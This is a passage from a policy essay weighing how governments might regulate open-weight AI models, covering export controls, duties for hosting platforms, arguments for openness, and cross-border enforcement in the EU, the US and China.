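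Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right points in the supply chain. The best argument for these controls is that chips and large data centres are much harder to copy than files, and nobody can run the largest models at scale without them.

Even controls on hardware can be evaded, though. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. Just Security objects that controls on open models would require identity checks, destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article accepts that export controls may gain time. A few months' delay could help if defenders used it to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but it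 would not protect anyone who left them unfixed.

### Licensing and reporting by hosts

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, calls for imposing duties on distribution platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, an approach CEPS considers the only one Europe hasn't tried. A licensed host might have to verify who uploads the most capable models, record which model each version came from, and report and remove copies without safeguards. These records would make it harder to modify models anonymously and give authorities information that developers no longer have.

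One objection to licensing hosts is that users would move to unlicensed ones, as some moved from Civitai to Tensor.Art. Small hosts might also close if they faced the same duties as Hugging Face, as some British hobby forums did before the Online Safety Act took effect. A rule based on a model's capabilities and number of downloads would spare most small hosts but would miss rarely downloaded models of private individuals. Victims of those models need a quick way to have them removed from hosts of any size.

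Some opponents of broader restrictions also see a role for companies that provide access to models, so the two sides are closer on this than their dispute over bans suggests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should drop export controls that don't work, but that firms providing access are often best placed to act.

### The argument against restriction

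Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves their use to places where nobody monitors it. In a survey he cites, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Restriction would also hurt lawful users, especially in countries without the computing power to train their own models. It would not prevent modification either, because people can also weaken closed models when developers let customers train them.

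If Gomes is right, strict rules also cause risk to migrate, as they did in American mortgage lending. He proposes building safeguards into the chips, which could log what they run or limit large jobs that nobody has approved. But removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that a limit on large jobs would not catch it. Gomes accepts that older chips and civil liberties concerns are also problems for his proposal.

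The survey shows that some employees use the tools despite a ban, but it doesn't show how many would have used them without one, so it can't establish that bans fail. Closed models are also less exposed to harmful retraining than open ones, because when a customer trains a closed model through the developer's service, the developer can inspect the training data and close the account. Gomes himself expects a supervised alternative to keep more users under observation, which supports combining restrictions with cheap lawful access rather than abandoning restrictions.

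### Openness as a defence

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, according to Sharma. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also opposes blanket bans. Most of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their argument has merit. Defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own computers, without sending details of their own security weaknesses to a supplier. Open models also let outside researchers check a developer's safety claims.

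On this view, governments should put less effort into trying to contain weights and more into preparing for their misuse. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which CEPS suggests could give defenders time to fix weaknesses, but only if smaller organisations get early access too. Anthropic first shared its Mythos model with companies such as Amazon and Apple, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access.

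Preparation works better against some harms than others. A hospital can use an open model to find and fix a security flaw before a criminal finds it, but a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her gains nothing from having the same image generator. Tse and colleagues leave open whether defences will improve faster than attackers' abilities. Small firms without IT staff would benefit more from publicly funded security help than from access to the weights alone.

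### Models first published abroad

The EU's rules cover any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but enforcing them is harder. CEPS points out that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk also don't need a representative in the EU.

A foreign developer can also clearly exclude the EU from a model's permitted market. If a company then gets the model abroad and builds it into a product for Europe, the Commission considers that company the model's provider. A five-person firm that downloads such a model for free could thus take on duties designed for the developer, perhaps including those for systemic risk, and a careless firm might never notice that it had them. This rule reduces the advantage of publishing abroad, but it moves the burden from a large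 developer to a small firm using its model.

National rules work best on organisations within a country's reach. A government can tell local hosts to remove a file, local clouds not to run it and its own agencies not to buy products based on it. According to Sharma, the US government was reportedly considering an order in September 2026 that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would affect legitimate start-ups that rent these models long before it affected a criminal with a private copy. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that bans also invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate.

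Because many of the best open models are Chinese, China's rules may matter more than those of the countries where people use them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced model weights. MacCarthy suggests that the United States seek narrow technical agreements with China, for instance on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and use access to the American market as leverage. Such an agreement could prevent a dangerous release that no importing country could undo, but it would not affect models people have already downloaded.
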